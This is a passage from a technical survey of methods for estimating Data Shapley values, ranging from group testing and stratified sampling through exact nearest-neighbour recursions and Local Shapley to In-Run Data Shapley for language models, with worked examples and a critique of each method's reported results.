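Jia and colleagues measure the combined error of the values as the square root of the sum of the squared errors. To keep that error below a fixed limit for n instances, the number of trainings grows in proportion to n² log n when sampling orders and n(log n)² when using group testing. For 1,000 instances, group testing needs about 145 times fewer trainings, ignoring constants. Lin and colleagues list a lower figure for group testing, √n(log n)², which doesn't match the corrected version of Jia and colleagues' paper. In a timing test on pictures of dogs and fish, group testing was faster by several orders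 of magnitude when there were many pictures.

The advantage has not held up well. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, first improve the method. A tighter proof cuts the required number of tests by a factor of about 8. They then add a dummy player that never changes the utility, so its value is zero. The difference between a real player's value and the dummy's is therefore the real player's value. The analyst needs only n differences instead of n(n − 1)/2, which reduces the number of tests by another factor of 2.

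They also show that group testing shares less information across players than it appears to, because a coalition that contains both i and j, or neither, contributes nothing to the estimated difference between them. With 1,000 players, only about 13% of the tests help with any given pair. Wang and Jia cite four studies, including one of their own, in which group testing had no observable advantage over sampling orders. Their explanation is that sampling orders measures each marginal contribution directly, as the difference between two scores from almost identical coalitions, so most of the variation in the scores cancels out. Group testing adds and subtracts whole scores from unrelated coalitions, and those scores vary far more than the differences do.

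### Concentrating on small coalitions

An instance tends to contribute more when it joins early, so an estimate from sampled orders depends on how often the instance happened to appear near the front. Stratified sampling removes this dependence by drawing a fixed number of coalitions of each size, averaging the contributions within each size, and then averaging across sizes.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of draws, the variance is lowest when each coalition size gets draws in proportion to the standard deviation of the contributions at that size. Those standard deviations are unknown in advance, but for many learning algorithms the largest effect that one more instance can have on the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(k + 1), where k is the size of the coalition. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest allocating draws in proportion to 1/(k + 1), which gives coalitions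 of one instance 50 times as many draws as coalitions of 99.

On the nine datasets, with 150 draws per instance, this rule gave variances 22 to 43 times lower than sampling orders did. Most of the improvement came from stratification, since equal numbers of draws for every size already gave variances 16 to 25 times lower. On a credit-card dataset, equal numbers worked slightly better than the rule.

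The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of stratified sampling because it counts draws instead of trained models. In a complete order, the analyst compares each new model with the previous one, so each contribution requires training one model. A stratified draw gives a contribution for only one instance and requires training two. But doubling the number of orders would only halve the variance of ordinary sampling, so the suggested rule still has at least a tenfold advantage for the same number of trained models.

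Models for small coalitions also take less compute to train, so Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, draw coalition sizes at random with small sizes more likely. They then divide each contribution by the probability of drawing its coalition size. This restores the equal weighting of sizes, so the method still estimates the same value.

Kwon and Zou used their mislabelled examples to argue that small coalitions should have more weight in the value itself. That argument and the one about sampling both rest on the fact that one instance has little effect on a model that already has plenty of data. An analyst can accept the argument about sampling and still want the ordinary Shapley value.

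### When identical data get different values

Sampling preserves most of the axioms. The credits in every complete order add up to v(N) − v(∅), so their averages do too, and the estimates satisfy efficiency exactly. A player who never changes the utility gets zero every time. Linearity also holds if the analyst uses the same orders for each utility. Symmetry fails because the sampled orders rarely put two identical players in equally favorable positions.

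In a data market, this failure would mean that two people who supplied the same data get different payments. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, tested for it by adding an exact copy of each of 50 training examples. Some pairs of copies received clearly different estimates under every sampling method they tried.

They propose weaker conditions that an estimate can realistically meet. If a player's exact value is zero, the estimate must be close to zero. If two players' exact values are equal, their estimates must be close. If one player is never less useful than another and sometimes more useful, the estimates must not reverse their order by more than a small margin. The margins allow for an absolute error ε₂ and a relative error ε₁, which is a fraction of the exact value. A set of estimates counts as fair if all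 three conditions hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

Whether they do depends on what Zhou and colleagues call the fidelity score of each estimate:

fᵢ = (|φᵢ| + ε₂/ε₁)² / variance of the estimate of φᵢ

A high score means the value is large compared with the noise in its estimate. When all the estimates come from the same orders, the chance of breaking the conditions is at most n/(ε₁²f), where f is the lowest score of any player. Because the bound depends on the lowest score, giving every player the same number of draws wastes effort on players whose values are already clear.

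Their remedy, greedy active estimation, always draws next for the player with the lowest fidelity score. It also uses earlier draws to estimate which coalition sizes matter most for each player and samples those more often, correcting for the uneven sampling as Ghorbani and colleagues do. On synthetic data with duplicated examples, it left fewer pairs violating the relaxed symmetry condition than the five other methods did. On a second dataset, Covertype, Zhou and colleagues measured the ratio between the two copies' estimates, and greedy active estimation again kept the two estimates closer together.

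The learning step can make the estimates worse. When Zhou and colleagues valued ten providers of credit-card data, ordinary sampling had an average error of 3.9%. Greedy active estimation had an error of 10% when it relied entirely on what it had learned about coalition sizes, but 2.1% when the researchers moved the sampling partway back towards treating all sizes alike. The greedy method also samples each player's contributions separately, so a model's score is no longer reused for consecutive contributions in an order, and the credits no longer add up exactly to the total improvement.

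### Values for data outside the training set

Even a perfect estimate applies to only one dataset. A hospital considering whether to buy a patient's records can't look up their value in a list that another hospital computed from its own patients. Ghorbani and colleagues address this with the distributional Shapley value, which averages a data point's value over all the datasets that might have come from the same population:

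ν(z) = average of φ(z) over datasets made up of z and m − 1 random draws from the population

They prove that z's value is simply the average change in the score when z joins a random sample from the population, where the sample size is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m − 1. Since z doesn't have to belong to any existing dataset, the analyst can value a record before anyone buys it. The value still depends on m, and usually falls as m grows.

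The basic algorithm follows the simpler definition. It draws a random sample and trains a model on it. Then, for each instance it is valuing, it trains another model on the sample plus that instance. This takes about as much computation as TMC-Shapley. The faster version draws small samples more often than large ones and computes values for only some of the instances. A regression model then predicts the rest from their features and labels. This is reasonable if similar instances have similar values. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that they do for learning algorithms that respond only slightly when one training instance replaces a similar one.

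The algorithm reportedly runs two orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. With both shortcuts, it ran 500 times faster on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. TMC-Shapley would have required too much computation to run on so many images, so the experiment did not compare the values directly. On smaller tasks, including breast cancer prediction with patient records from the UK Biobank, agreement with the slow version declined gradually as the analysts cut the computing time. Even with the most aggressive shortcuts, removing the instances with the highest estimated values sharply reduced accuracy.

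Ghorbani and colleagues also simulated data sales using four datasets. A seller computed distributional values without seeing the buyers' data, and each buyer then ran TMC-Shapley on the purchased and existing data together. The seller's and buyers' rankings generally agreed well. Where the correlation was only about 0.6, they still agreed on the purchase's total value. The buyers' data came from a population similar to the seller's, a similarity that a transfer-learning team can't assume.

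In *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, Jia and Pei (2026) consider players who each have their own population of data. One of their examples is a hospital with a million patient records that may share only 500 in each round of training. A different 500 would give the hospital a different Shapley value, so its value has a mean and a variance. The same applies to a source patient whose recordings are a small sample of their day-to-day speech.

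The basic method repeatedly draws fresh data for every player and estimates the Shapley values from random orders of the players. In one test, ten players held wines of different alcohol content and contributed samples to a model of wine quality. The estimated means had a variance of 0.000062 with 10 draws and 1,000 orders per draw, but only 0.000011 with 100 draws and 100 orders per draw, the same total number of orders. For reliable means, more draws are therefore better than more orders per draw. Estimating the variance of the values reliably also takes many orders per draw, because sampling error within each draw otherwise looks like variation in the data.

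Collecting fresh data may be expensive or not allowed, so Jia and Pei's pooled method takes one larger sample from each player at the start and then resamples from it. A refinement takes larger resamples from players whose data vary more, which they report substantially reduces the variance of the estimates with little extra overhead. But resampling can't reveal variation that the original pool missed, so a patient who made all their recordings in one good week would still look more consistent than they are.

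## Exact values for nearest-neighbour models

Computing exact Data Shapley values for a k-nearest-neighbour classifier requires neither random sampling nor repeated training. The classifier stores its training instances, finds the k most similar to each new case, and uses the share with each label as that label's probability. With k = 5, if three of a voice recording's nearest neighbours are labelled "Parkinson's" and two are labelled "healthy", the recording gets a 60% probability of Parkinson's. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) showed how to compute every instance's exact value for this classifier. Most of the computation is sorting the instances by distance.

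### From the farthest instance to the nearest

The utility for one validation case is the share of the vote that goes to the right label:

v(S) = (number of the k nearest instances in S with the right label) / k

When an instance joins a coalition that already contains k or more nearer instances, it gets no vote and its marginal contribution to this score is zero. Otherwise it gets one vote and may replace the farthest of the previous voters.

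The N instances are numbered from 1, the nearest, to N, the farthest. No other instance lies between two consecutive instances, i and i + 1, so adding either to a coalition that contains neither has the same effect, apart from their labels. If the coalition already has k nearer instances, neither would vote. If it has fewer, either would vote and displace the same instance. The resulting scores differ only if one label is right and the other wrong, and the difference is then 1/k.

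The gap between the two values is therefore 1/k times the probability that fewer than k of the i − 1 nearer instances have already joined. In a random order, a newcomer is equally likely to take any of the i places among itself and those nearer instances. The probability is k/i if i is larger than k, and 1 otherwise. Writing rᵢ = 1 for a right label and rᵢ = 0 for a wrong one gives

φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁) / max(k, i)

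The calculation starts with the farthest instance, which votes only if fewer than k others have joined before it. This happens in k of its N possible positions in the order, and its vote adds r_N/k, so φ_N = r_N/N if there are at least k instances.

Suppose the validation case is a recording from someone with Parkinson's, k = 1, and the training set has three recordings. From nearest to farthest, their labels are right, wrong and right. The recursion gives

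φ₃ = 1/3 = 0.333

φ₂ = 0.333 + (0 − 1)/2 = −0.167

φ₁ = −0.167 + (1 − 0)/1 = 0.833

The values add up to 1, the utility of the full set. The middle one is easy to check by listing the coalitions that the second recording could join:

| Coalition | Score before | Score after | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| nearest | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| farthest | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| nearest and farthest | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

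Only the third row shows a change, so the value is 1/6 × (−1) = −0.167.

Leave-one-out would give the second and third recordings zero, because the nearest recording still determines the prediction when either is removed. In general, it gives zero to every instance outside the k nearest. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019) prove in *Scalability vs. Utility* that, under a mild condition on the data, if one instance has a higher Shapley value than another for a given validation case, it also adds more on average to a random set of other data. Leave-one-out guarantees this only for pairs within the k nearest.

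The recursion also does not account for the size of the gap between distances, so two instances next to each other in the distance order always get the same value if they have the same label.

### What the calculation costs

The method sorts the training instances separately for each validation case, and an instance's final value is the average of its values over those cases. Sorting takes time proportional to N log N, and the recursion takes one pass through the sorted list. With k = 1, Jia and colleagues needed 0.78 seconds per validation image to value 60,000 training images from CIFAR-10, 11 seconds for a million images from ImageNet, and 203 seconds for ten million photos from Flickr. At that speed, valuing the ImageNet set with 1,000 validation images would take about three hours. The approximation method from their earlier paper did not finish within four hours on 1,000 training instances.

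Sorting the whole list is unnecessary if some error is acceptable. Beyond the k nearest, the i-th nearest instance has a value between −1/i and 1/i, so an analyst who accepts an error of 0.1 for each validation case can ignore everything beyond about the tenth neighbour. Jia and colleagues find the nearest instances with locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar instances the same short code. This made the calculation three to five times faster. But most instances in a large dataset have values far below 0.1, so the shortcut is better for finding the few most influential instances for a case than for setting payments.

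The method also works for predicting numbers, such as a severity score, in the same N log N time. If nearer neighbours get more weight in the vote, the exact calculation in the 2019 paper takes time proportional to Nᵏ, although *Local Shapley* cites a 2025 algorithm that takes only near-linear time. If each player is a person with many recordings, the time grows as Mᵏ for M people, which is little help to a small transfer-learning project. With 20 source patients and k = 5, 20⁵ is 3.2 million, about three times the 2²⁰ coalitions that direct calculation would evaluate. With k = 1, only each person's nearest recording can matter, and the quick method works again.

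### The 2023 correction

The original utility divides by k even when a coalition has fewer than k members. With k = 5, a coalition containing one correctly labelled recording scores 0.2, although a real classifier with only that recording would give the right answer a probability of 1. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, divide by the number of votes cast instead. They also give the empty coalition a score of 1/C, the accuracy of random guessing among C classes. Their recursion has more terms but takes the same N log N time.

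In the three-recording example, the empty coalition now scores 0.5 instead of 0. The values become 0.667, −0.333 and 0.167 and add up to 0.5, the improvement over guessing. Every value falls by the same amount, so the ranking is unchanged.

With a larger k, the correction also adds a small bonus to every instance that has the right label for the validation case, however far away it is. Subtracting one recursion from the other shows that the bonus is

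(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / (N − 1)

For k = 5 and 1,000 instances, that is about 0.0013. If the validation set has the same number of cases in each class, every training instance receives the same average bonus, so the correction can't change the ranking.

This helps to explain why the correction makes so little difference to finding labelling errors. Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets, set k to 5, and flagged the lowest-valued tenth of the instances. The correction left the F1 score unchanged on six datasets, including three image collections with classes of roughly equal size, and raised it by at most 0.015 on the other seven.

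The correction matters more when zero is used as the cutoff between useful and harmful data. In *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) split training sets into 20 groups by value and called a group harmful if removing it improved the nearest-neighbour classifier. On average over nine datasets, 56% of the harmful instances had positive values under the original method and 42% under the corrected one. In a set of 10,000 film-review sentences, removing the 1,452 instances with negative values raised accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6%. Removing another 4,548, all with positive values, raised it to 89.8%.

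Yang and colleagues attribute the positive values of harmful instances to very small coalitions. Under the original utility, the farthest instance can add to the utility only in a coalition with fewer than k other members, and its value can never be negative. The recursion starts from that value and carries it into the values of all the other instances. They therefore set the values of a chosen number of the farthest instances to zero and start the recursion from a nearer one, which cut the average share of harmful instances with positive values to 10%. This is compatible with Kwon and Zou's finding that small coalitions are best for detecting wrong labels, because an instance's value can be too high and still rank among the lowest.

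### Standing in for a neural network

People rarely classify photographs by comparing raw pixels, because two pictures of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. Instead, analysts usually pass each instance through a neural network and keep its embedding, the list of numbers the network computes just before its final layer. Photographs with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. Analysts then run the nearest-neighbour recursion on distances between embeddings and use the results in place of the network's own Data Shapley values.

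Jia and colleagues suggested this in 2019, choosing k so that the nearest-neighbour classifier performs about as well as the network. *Online Class-Incremental Continual Learning with Adversarial Shapley Value* (2020) applies the recursion to the embeddings of stored examples to judge which best preserve what a network has already learned. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) still lists the method among the faster substitutes for retraining.

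Part of the case for the stand-in is its accuracy. On embeddings from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the Flickr photos, a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 5 was 80%, 84% and 98% accurate, while logistic regression was 87%, 82% and 96% accurate. But two models can be equally accurate and depend on different training data. Jia and colleagues also compared the values for nearest neighbours and logistic regression on Iris, a small table of flower measurements, and describe them as correlated. This is weak evidence about neural networks, since neither model is one.

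Wu and colleagues tested the nearest-neighbour stand-in on practical tasks such as finding wrong labels, summarising a dataset and adapting a model to a new domain. It did about as well as slower methods, and often better, while running orders of magnitude faster. Ghorbani and Zou's sampling methods could handle only about 1,000 instances with simple models. These results support using the stand-in for such tasks, but they don't show that its values match the network's, because many different sets of values could rank the same mislabelled images lowest.

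Wu and colleagues add the condition that the embeddings should come from a network trained on a different dataset. Otherwise the data being valued have already shaped the distances. When a coalition of ten images is scored, the classifier would still be using features learned from all the others, and those images would get no credit for them. Jia and colleagues propose taking the embeddings from the network one wants to explain, which breaks this condition if that network learned from the data being valued. Even with outside embeddings, the values describe only the last step of the prediction and leave out any effect the training data would have had on the features the network learns.

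### Local Shapley

*Local Shapley* applies the idea of neighbourhoods to other models without replacing them with nearest-neighbour models. For each test case, the analyst chooses a support set, the training instances that can noticeably affect the prediction. Instances outside the support set get a value of zero for that case. For those inside it, the analyst calculates ordinary Shapley values by retraining the actual model on coalitions of support-set members. A support set of ten instances has 1,024 coalitions, regardless of the size of the full training set.

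The support set depends on the model. For a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, the set contains the training instances that reached the same last question as the test case. For a graph neural network, which here classifies scientific papers using their citation links, the set contains the papers within two links of the test paper. The analyst fixes these sets in advance using a model trained once on all the data.

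Excluding distant data usually changes the values, even for nearest neighbours. If the support set in the three-recording example contains only the two nearest recordings, their values are 1 and 0 instead of 0.833 and −0.167. The wrongly labelled recording now has a value of 0 because its only harm was to displace the farthest recording, which has been excluded. Excluding distant data does give exact values for a different version of the classifier, in which every instance within a fixed distance gets a vote.

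For other models, the accuracy depends on a stability assumption. Each outside instance u may change the marginal contribution of a support-set member by at most some amount ℓ(u), and the effects of several outsiders may at most add up. The error in that member's value is then no larger than

½ × Σ ℓ(u)

where the sum covers all the outsiders. The half appears because each outsider joins before the member in only half of the orders. The bound is useful if the outsiders' effects are tiny, but thousands of small effects can still add up to a large error. *Local Shapley* acknowledges that the assumption may fail for models in which every training instance influences all the parameters. The bound also doesn't cover the outsiders' own values, which the method simply sets to zero.

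The rest of the saving comes from reusing trained models. Each coalition's score contributes to the value of every member of a support set, and similar test cases often have overlapping support sets. The exact algorithm trains each distinct coalition once, for the first test case that needs it, and then scores the same model on all the other test cases whose support sets contain that coalition. No algorithm can calculate these local values exactly with fewer trainings. For larger support sets, a second algorithm samples coalitions and reuses the models in the same way. Its published update rule is unbiased if all the support sets are the same size, but it doesn't correct for reusing a coalition drawn from one test case's support set on a test case with a larger or smaller set.

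The sampling version was the fastest method on all four of the models in the experiments:

| Model and training data | Ordinary sampling | TMC-Shapley | Local Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted nearest neighbours, 1,000 handwritten digits | 59 hours | 2.2 hours | 88 seconds |
| Decision tree, 105 flowers | 24 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Support vector machine, 398 tumour samples | 28 hours | 47 minutes | 4 minutes |
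| Graph neural network, 1,708 scientific papers | 56 hours | 34 hours | 2 hours |

Agreement with the values from ordinary sampling was less impressive. The correlation was 0.84 for weighted nearest neighbours, 0.52 for the graph network, and between these for the other two. Some of the disagreement may come from the reference values, which are themselves estimates, and training a neural network adds noise.

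A larger support set brings the values closer together. For weighted nearest neighbours, the correlation rose from 0.44 with one instance to 0.72 with five, 0.84 with ten and 0.90 with twenty. Going from ten to twenty added less than two seconds to the running time. Yet three instances were enough for choosing training data. A classifier trained on the top-valued tenth of the digits was 71.7% accurate with support sets of three and 70.5% with sets of twenty. With values from ordinary sampling, it was 60.0% accurate.

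Choosing the wrong kind of neighbourhood did much more damage. When the graph network's support sets contained papers with similar words instead of papers linked by citations, the correlation with ordinary sampling fell from 0.52 to about 0.1. Two papers can use the same vocabulary and have almost no effect on each other's predictions if no chain of citations connects them. Nearest-neighbour stand-ins could fail in the same way, although this test measured similarity from the papers' words and not from the network's embeddings.

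Local Shapley still requires retraining the model. The two-hour run on the graph network trained the model 1.7 million times across eight GPUs, which was feasible because the network had only two layers and each training set was small.

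## Estimating the values without retraining

GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, takes about four days to train once on a single GPU. Training it 1.7 million times, as Local Shapley did with its small graph network, would take more than 18,000 years. So for models of this size, researchers have looked for ways to get the values from one ordinary training run, or to predict them from a limited number of runs.

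### Treating each training step as a game

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* introduces In-Run Data Shapley. In neural network training, each step of gradient descent usually uses the summed gradients of a small batch of instances. The method treats each step as a separate game among the instances in its batch.

The utility of a coalition S is the amount by which the validation loss would fall if only the members of S contributed to the step:

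vₜ(S) = L(validation case; θₜ) − L(validation case; θₜ − αΣ∇L(z; θₜ))

Here θₜ is the set of parameters before step t, α is the learning rate, and the sum runs over the instances z in S. (The paper prints the utility with the opposite sign, but its experiments treat negative values as harmful, as here.)

A batch of 16 instances has 65,536 coalitions, far too many to score at every step. But one step changes the parameters only slightly, so a simple approximation works well. The first-order version assumes that the validation loss changes at a constant rate as the parameters move. Each instance then contributes the same amount to every coalition, and its value is

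φ_z = α × ∇L(validation case; θₜ) · ∇L(z; θₜ)

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the products. It is positive when learning from z moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the validation loss.

Because an example's contribution doesn't depend on which other examples are in the batch, the Shapley axioms have little effect on the result. Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value would give the same number, as does TracIn-Ideal, a measure of influence that Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020 without using game theory. The first-order version also doesn't account for redundancy within a batch, so two copies of a recording both get full credit.

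The second-order version takes account of how the slope of the validation loss changes as the parameters move. A table of numbers called the Hessian, H, describes this curvature. If G is the sum of all the gradients in the batch, then

φ_z = α × ∇L(validation case) · ∇L(z) − (α²/2) × ∇L(z) · HG

The new term comes from pairs of instances, whose joint effects the Shapley value splits equally. Suppose a model has two parameters, the learning rate is 0.01, the validation gradient is (2, −1), and the curvature is 10 in both directions. The batch contains three recordings, and the second is a copy of the first:

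| Recording | Gradient | First-order value | Second-order value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| Copy | (3, 1) | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| Unrelated | (−1, 1) | −0.030 | −0.029 |

Without the copy in the batch, the original's second-order value would be 0.046.

An instance gets zero for any step whose batch does not include it. Because the Shapley value is linear, the analyst can add up an instance's values over all steps and over several validation cases. Apart from approximation error, the totals for all instances add up to the fall in validation loss over the whole run.

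### Dot products without separate gradients

Training software normally computes the sum of a batch's gradients in one backward pass. Computing each instance's gradient separately would take a pass per instance, and storing all the gradients would take a lot of memory. In-Run Data Shapley avoids the extra passes and the storage with a technique called the ghost dot-product.

Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. For one instance, let a be the layer's input and b the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Every entry in the gradient of the weights is an entry of a times an entry of b. For two instances, the dot product of these gradients therefore simplifies to

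(a₁ · a₂) × (b₁ · b₂)

and adding this up over the layers gives the dot product for the whole network. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a layer's gradient has a million entries, but the formula needs only four lists of 1,000 numbers. For text, the calculation adds up similar products for every pair of positions in the two passages.

Ordinary training produces a and b for every instance. The researchers add the validation case to the batch, run one backward pass, and compute the products. They use only the training instances to compute the parameter update, so the model doesn't learn from the validation case. Second-order values need only one more backward pass, because HG is the same for every instance in the batch.

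*Data Shapley in One Training Run* reports that ordinary training of GPT-2 Small processed 76.2 instances per second. Computing first-order values during training reduced the speed to 70.5, and computing second-order values reduced it to 34.4. Computing the gradients separately would have reduced these speeds to 4.2 and 1.8, respectively.

The validation data must be available before training starts. If they arrive later, an analyst can approximate the values from saved copies of the partly trained model, but the results can depend heavily on which copies the analyst uses.

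To check the approximation, the researchers used 1,000 sampled orders to estimate the values of the 16 instances in one step of GPT-2's training. The first-order values differed from these estimates by a root mean squared error of about 0.0003. This shows that the formula works within a step, but it doesn't test whether the totals resemble retraining-based values.

### What the values found in a language model's training data

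The researchers trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens, or word fragments, from the Pile, a public collection of text from many kinds of sources. About 16% of the passages had negative second-order values. A new model trained without those passages needed around 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. That figure doesn't include the compute used in the first run, which produced the values.

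Some of the rejected passages were plainly useless, such as strings of meaningless numbers and documents from a medical archive that contained only blank space. Others looked normal, but the researchers suspect that they differed too much from the validation text, which would make them unhelpful for that test without making them bad data. Training also sped up, though slightly less, when passages were removed based on influence functions, which approximate leave-one-out values from the finished model.

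Because the values accumulate step by step, they also show when in training the data help. When the validation example was a mathematical text, scientific papers from arXiv contributed far more than their share of the Pile. General web pages helped during the first few steps, then briefly did harm, and eventually made almost no difference. The researchers attribute this to general text teaching basic grammar and common knowledge, which the model needs to learn only once.

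For another experiment, the researchers took three passages from the training data and asked GPT-4 to produce four kinds of related text for each. They then used each new text as the validation case and ranked about 320,000 training passages by value. The table gives the average rank of the original passage, with ordinary word matching for comparison:

| Validation text | In-Run, first order | In-Run, second order | Influence functions | Word matching |
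|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the original passage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Different text on a similar topic | 145.6 | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

In one case, the original was about a Malaysian band recruiting new musicians, and the "similar topic" text was a story about a violinist discovering jazz. The two share almost no wording, but the original still ranked near the top. Word matching did better on heavy paraphrases, probably because the paraphrases kept the names of people and songs.

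The researchers argue that copyright owners should therefore receive a share of the revenue even when a model's output doesn't resemble their work. The ranks alone are weak support for this. A rank of 142 puts a passage in the top 0.05%, but it doesn't measure the size of the contribution or whether the model would have written a noticeably different story without that passage. The test also used only three originals.

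Word matching was also sometimes better at finding relevant sources. When the validation text was legal, legal documents were 73 times as common among the 1,000 passages that word matching ranked highest as in the Pile overall, compared with 17 times for second-order In-Run values. For computer code, the In-Run values did better, at 29 times compared with 19 for word matching.

### Models trained with Adam

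The formulas above assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step is a fixed multiple of the summed gradients. Most language models are trained with Adam or a close variant, which keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares and rescales the step for each parameter. GPT-2 was trained with such a variant in the Pile experiments, but the values of its training data were computed with a formula for SGD.

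Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, tested how much the choice of optimizer matters. They valued the same data under SGD and under Adam using truncated Monte Carlo Shapley, which retrains the model. The correlation between the two sets of values was only 0.058. Sampling noise may account for some of the disagreement, but the values also seem to depend on the optimizer.

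The Adam version of In-Run Data Shapley replaces each training example's gradient with the step Adam would take for that example, treating the running averages from earlier steps as fixed. Adam's rescaling breaks the ghost dot-product, so this version uses a linear approximation instead. The approximate values had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the exact formula, and GPT-2 Small trained at 95% of its normal speed with almost no extra memory.

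Ding and colleagues measured the effect of individual Adam steps directly and found a correlation of 0.999 between the exact formula's estimates and the measured effects. They report a correlation of 0.84 for the SGD formula in the same test, but 0.74 and 0.11 elsewhere in the paper, so it is hard to say how inaccurate that formula is.

A repeat of the paraphrase test used a smaller language model and about 1,000 training passages. The Adam version ranked the original 3.4 on average for near-copies, 6.6 for paraphrases, 96.6 for heavy paraphrases and 69.4 for similar topics. The SGD version's average ranks were between 150 and 233, even for near-copies. But in the Pile experiment, the SGD version ranked the original first out of 320,000 on a model that had also been trained with a variant of Adam, so using the wrong optimizer's formula can't fully explain its failure here.

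The Adam values were moderately useful for choosing which data to remove from a set of 5,000 film-review sentences. A classifier reached 88.8% accuracy after the lowest-valued 10% was dropped, compared with 87.0% after a random 10% was dropped. With 30% removed, the accuracies were 86.8% and 86.0%.

The largest model in these two papers, Pythia-410M, has 410 million parameters. The low overhead suggests that the method would be computationally feasible on larger models, but the experiments don't show how accurate or useful the values would be for those models.

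### One model or a learning algorithm?

In-Run Data Shapley measures how much an instance lowered one particular model's validation loss at the steps where the model trained on it. Its values therefore describe that model rather than the learning algorithm in general, and they can differ from retraining-based values even without estimation error.

Source patients A and B from the earlier example have interchangeable recordings, so their retraining-based values would be equal. If the model trains on A's recordings early and B's much later, however, B's recordings improve it little, and A gets most of the in-run credit. The in-run values still satisfy the symmetry axiom, but only because the order of training affects what each patient contributes in the in-run game, so A and B are not interchangeable there. In the Pile experiment, the average value of a passage shrank towards zero as training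 progressed, so payments based on in-run values would partly reward passages for coming early in a random order.

Every step's game starts from parameters that the whole dataset has shaped, so the in-run utility of a coalition also isn't the score of any model trained on that coalition alone. An instance gets no credit for preparing the model to learn from later data.

These features are acceptable, and even desirable, when the question concerns a model already in use, because the order in which it happened to see its training data helped shape it. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* gives two more arguments for in-run values. Recalculating them for the same run gives the same answer, whereas retraining-based estimates can change with the random seed. An analyst who retrains on small coalitions must also decide each time whether to change settings such as the learning rate, which developers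 normally adjust to the amount of data. This decision affects the resulting values, and the in-run method avoids it.

Retraining-based values are better for decisions about future models. A hospital choosing which patients to pay for next year's training data has little use for values that depend on the order in which last year's model saw each patient's data. Retraining also works for any learning algorithm, including those that don't learn in steps, such as decision trees, and requires no changes to the training code.

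### Predicting the scores of untried coalitions

Retraining-based values take less computation if a model's score can be predicted without training it. In the three-patient example, a team that knows A and B have nearly identical recordings could train a model on A and C, find a utility of 0.5, and guess that B and C would also give about 0.5.

*DUPRE* (Pham, Sim and colleagues, 2025) turns this guess into a method for valuing the data of several owners. It trains models on some coalitions and predicts the scores of the rest with a Gaussian process, which gives more influence to the known scores of similar coalitions and attaches a margin of uncertainty to each prediction. Since a Shapley value is a weighted sum of these scores, the uncertainty in the predictions carries over directly to each owner's value.

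To measure how similar two coalitions are, DUPRE compares their pooled data, with the labels included as extra coordinates. It projects both datasets onto a random line, sorts the points, and measures how far one set would have to move to match the other, then averages the result over many lines. This distance compares the datasets' distributions but ignores their sizes, so ten recordings and a thousand similar ones can be close together, although the thousand would probably train a better model.

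With eight data owners there are 256 coalitions. Pham and colleagues trained models on 100 of them and predicted the others:

| Data | Correlation with exact values | Time with DUPRE | Time to train on every coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.901 | 5,893 seconds | 12,458 seconds |
| California house prices | 0.775 | 543 seconds | 950 seconds |

So DUPRE took roughly half the time. At a correlation of 0.901, its CIFAR-10 ranking still put about five of the 28 pairs of owners in the wrong order. Training on ten more coalitions raised the correlation to 0.934 when they were chosen to reduce the uncertainty most, and to 0.911 when they were chosen at random.

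A simpler Gaussian process, given only the list of owners in each coalition and not their data, had a correlation of 0.785 on CIFAR-10 and took 4,120 seconds. Using the data clearly helped in that test, but it made less difference in a harder one with 20 owners, who each held between 100 and 2,000 film reviews. Some of these owners had only positive or only negative reviews. With 5,000 trained and 20,000 predicted coalitions, DUPRE's correlation was 0.736 and the simpler version's was 0.710. Pham and colleagues warn that the predictions won't be accurate for every dataset, and recommend checking them against held-out coalitions.

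### A network that outputs the values

DUPRE still has to combine the scores into values. In *Fast-DataShapley*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025) train a neural network, the explainer, to output the values directly. Given a new case and a predicted label, the explainer returns one number for each training instance. They intend it for services that would pay data providers for every prediction and could not retrain for each new case.

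The explainer learns without ever seeing a correct Shapley value. It relies on a known mathematical result: if each player must get one fixed number, and the numbers must add up to the total improvement, then the Shapley values are the numbers that best predict the coalitions' utilities under a particular weighting. The training procedure repeats four steps:

1. Draw a case, a label and a coalition S. The probability of drawing S is proportional to (n − 1) / [C × |S| × (n − |S|)], where C is the number of coalitions of that size.
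2. Train a model on S and record the probability v(S) that it gives to the label.
3. Ask the explainer for its values φᵢ, and shift them all equally so that they add up to v(N) − v(∅).
4. Adjust the explainer to reduce [v(S) − v(∅) − Σφᵢ]², where the sum covers the members of S.

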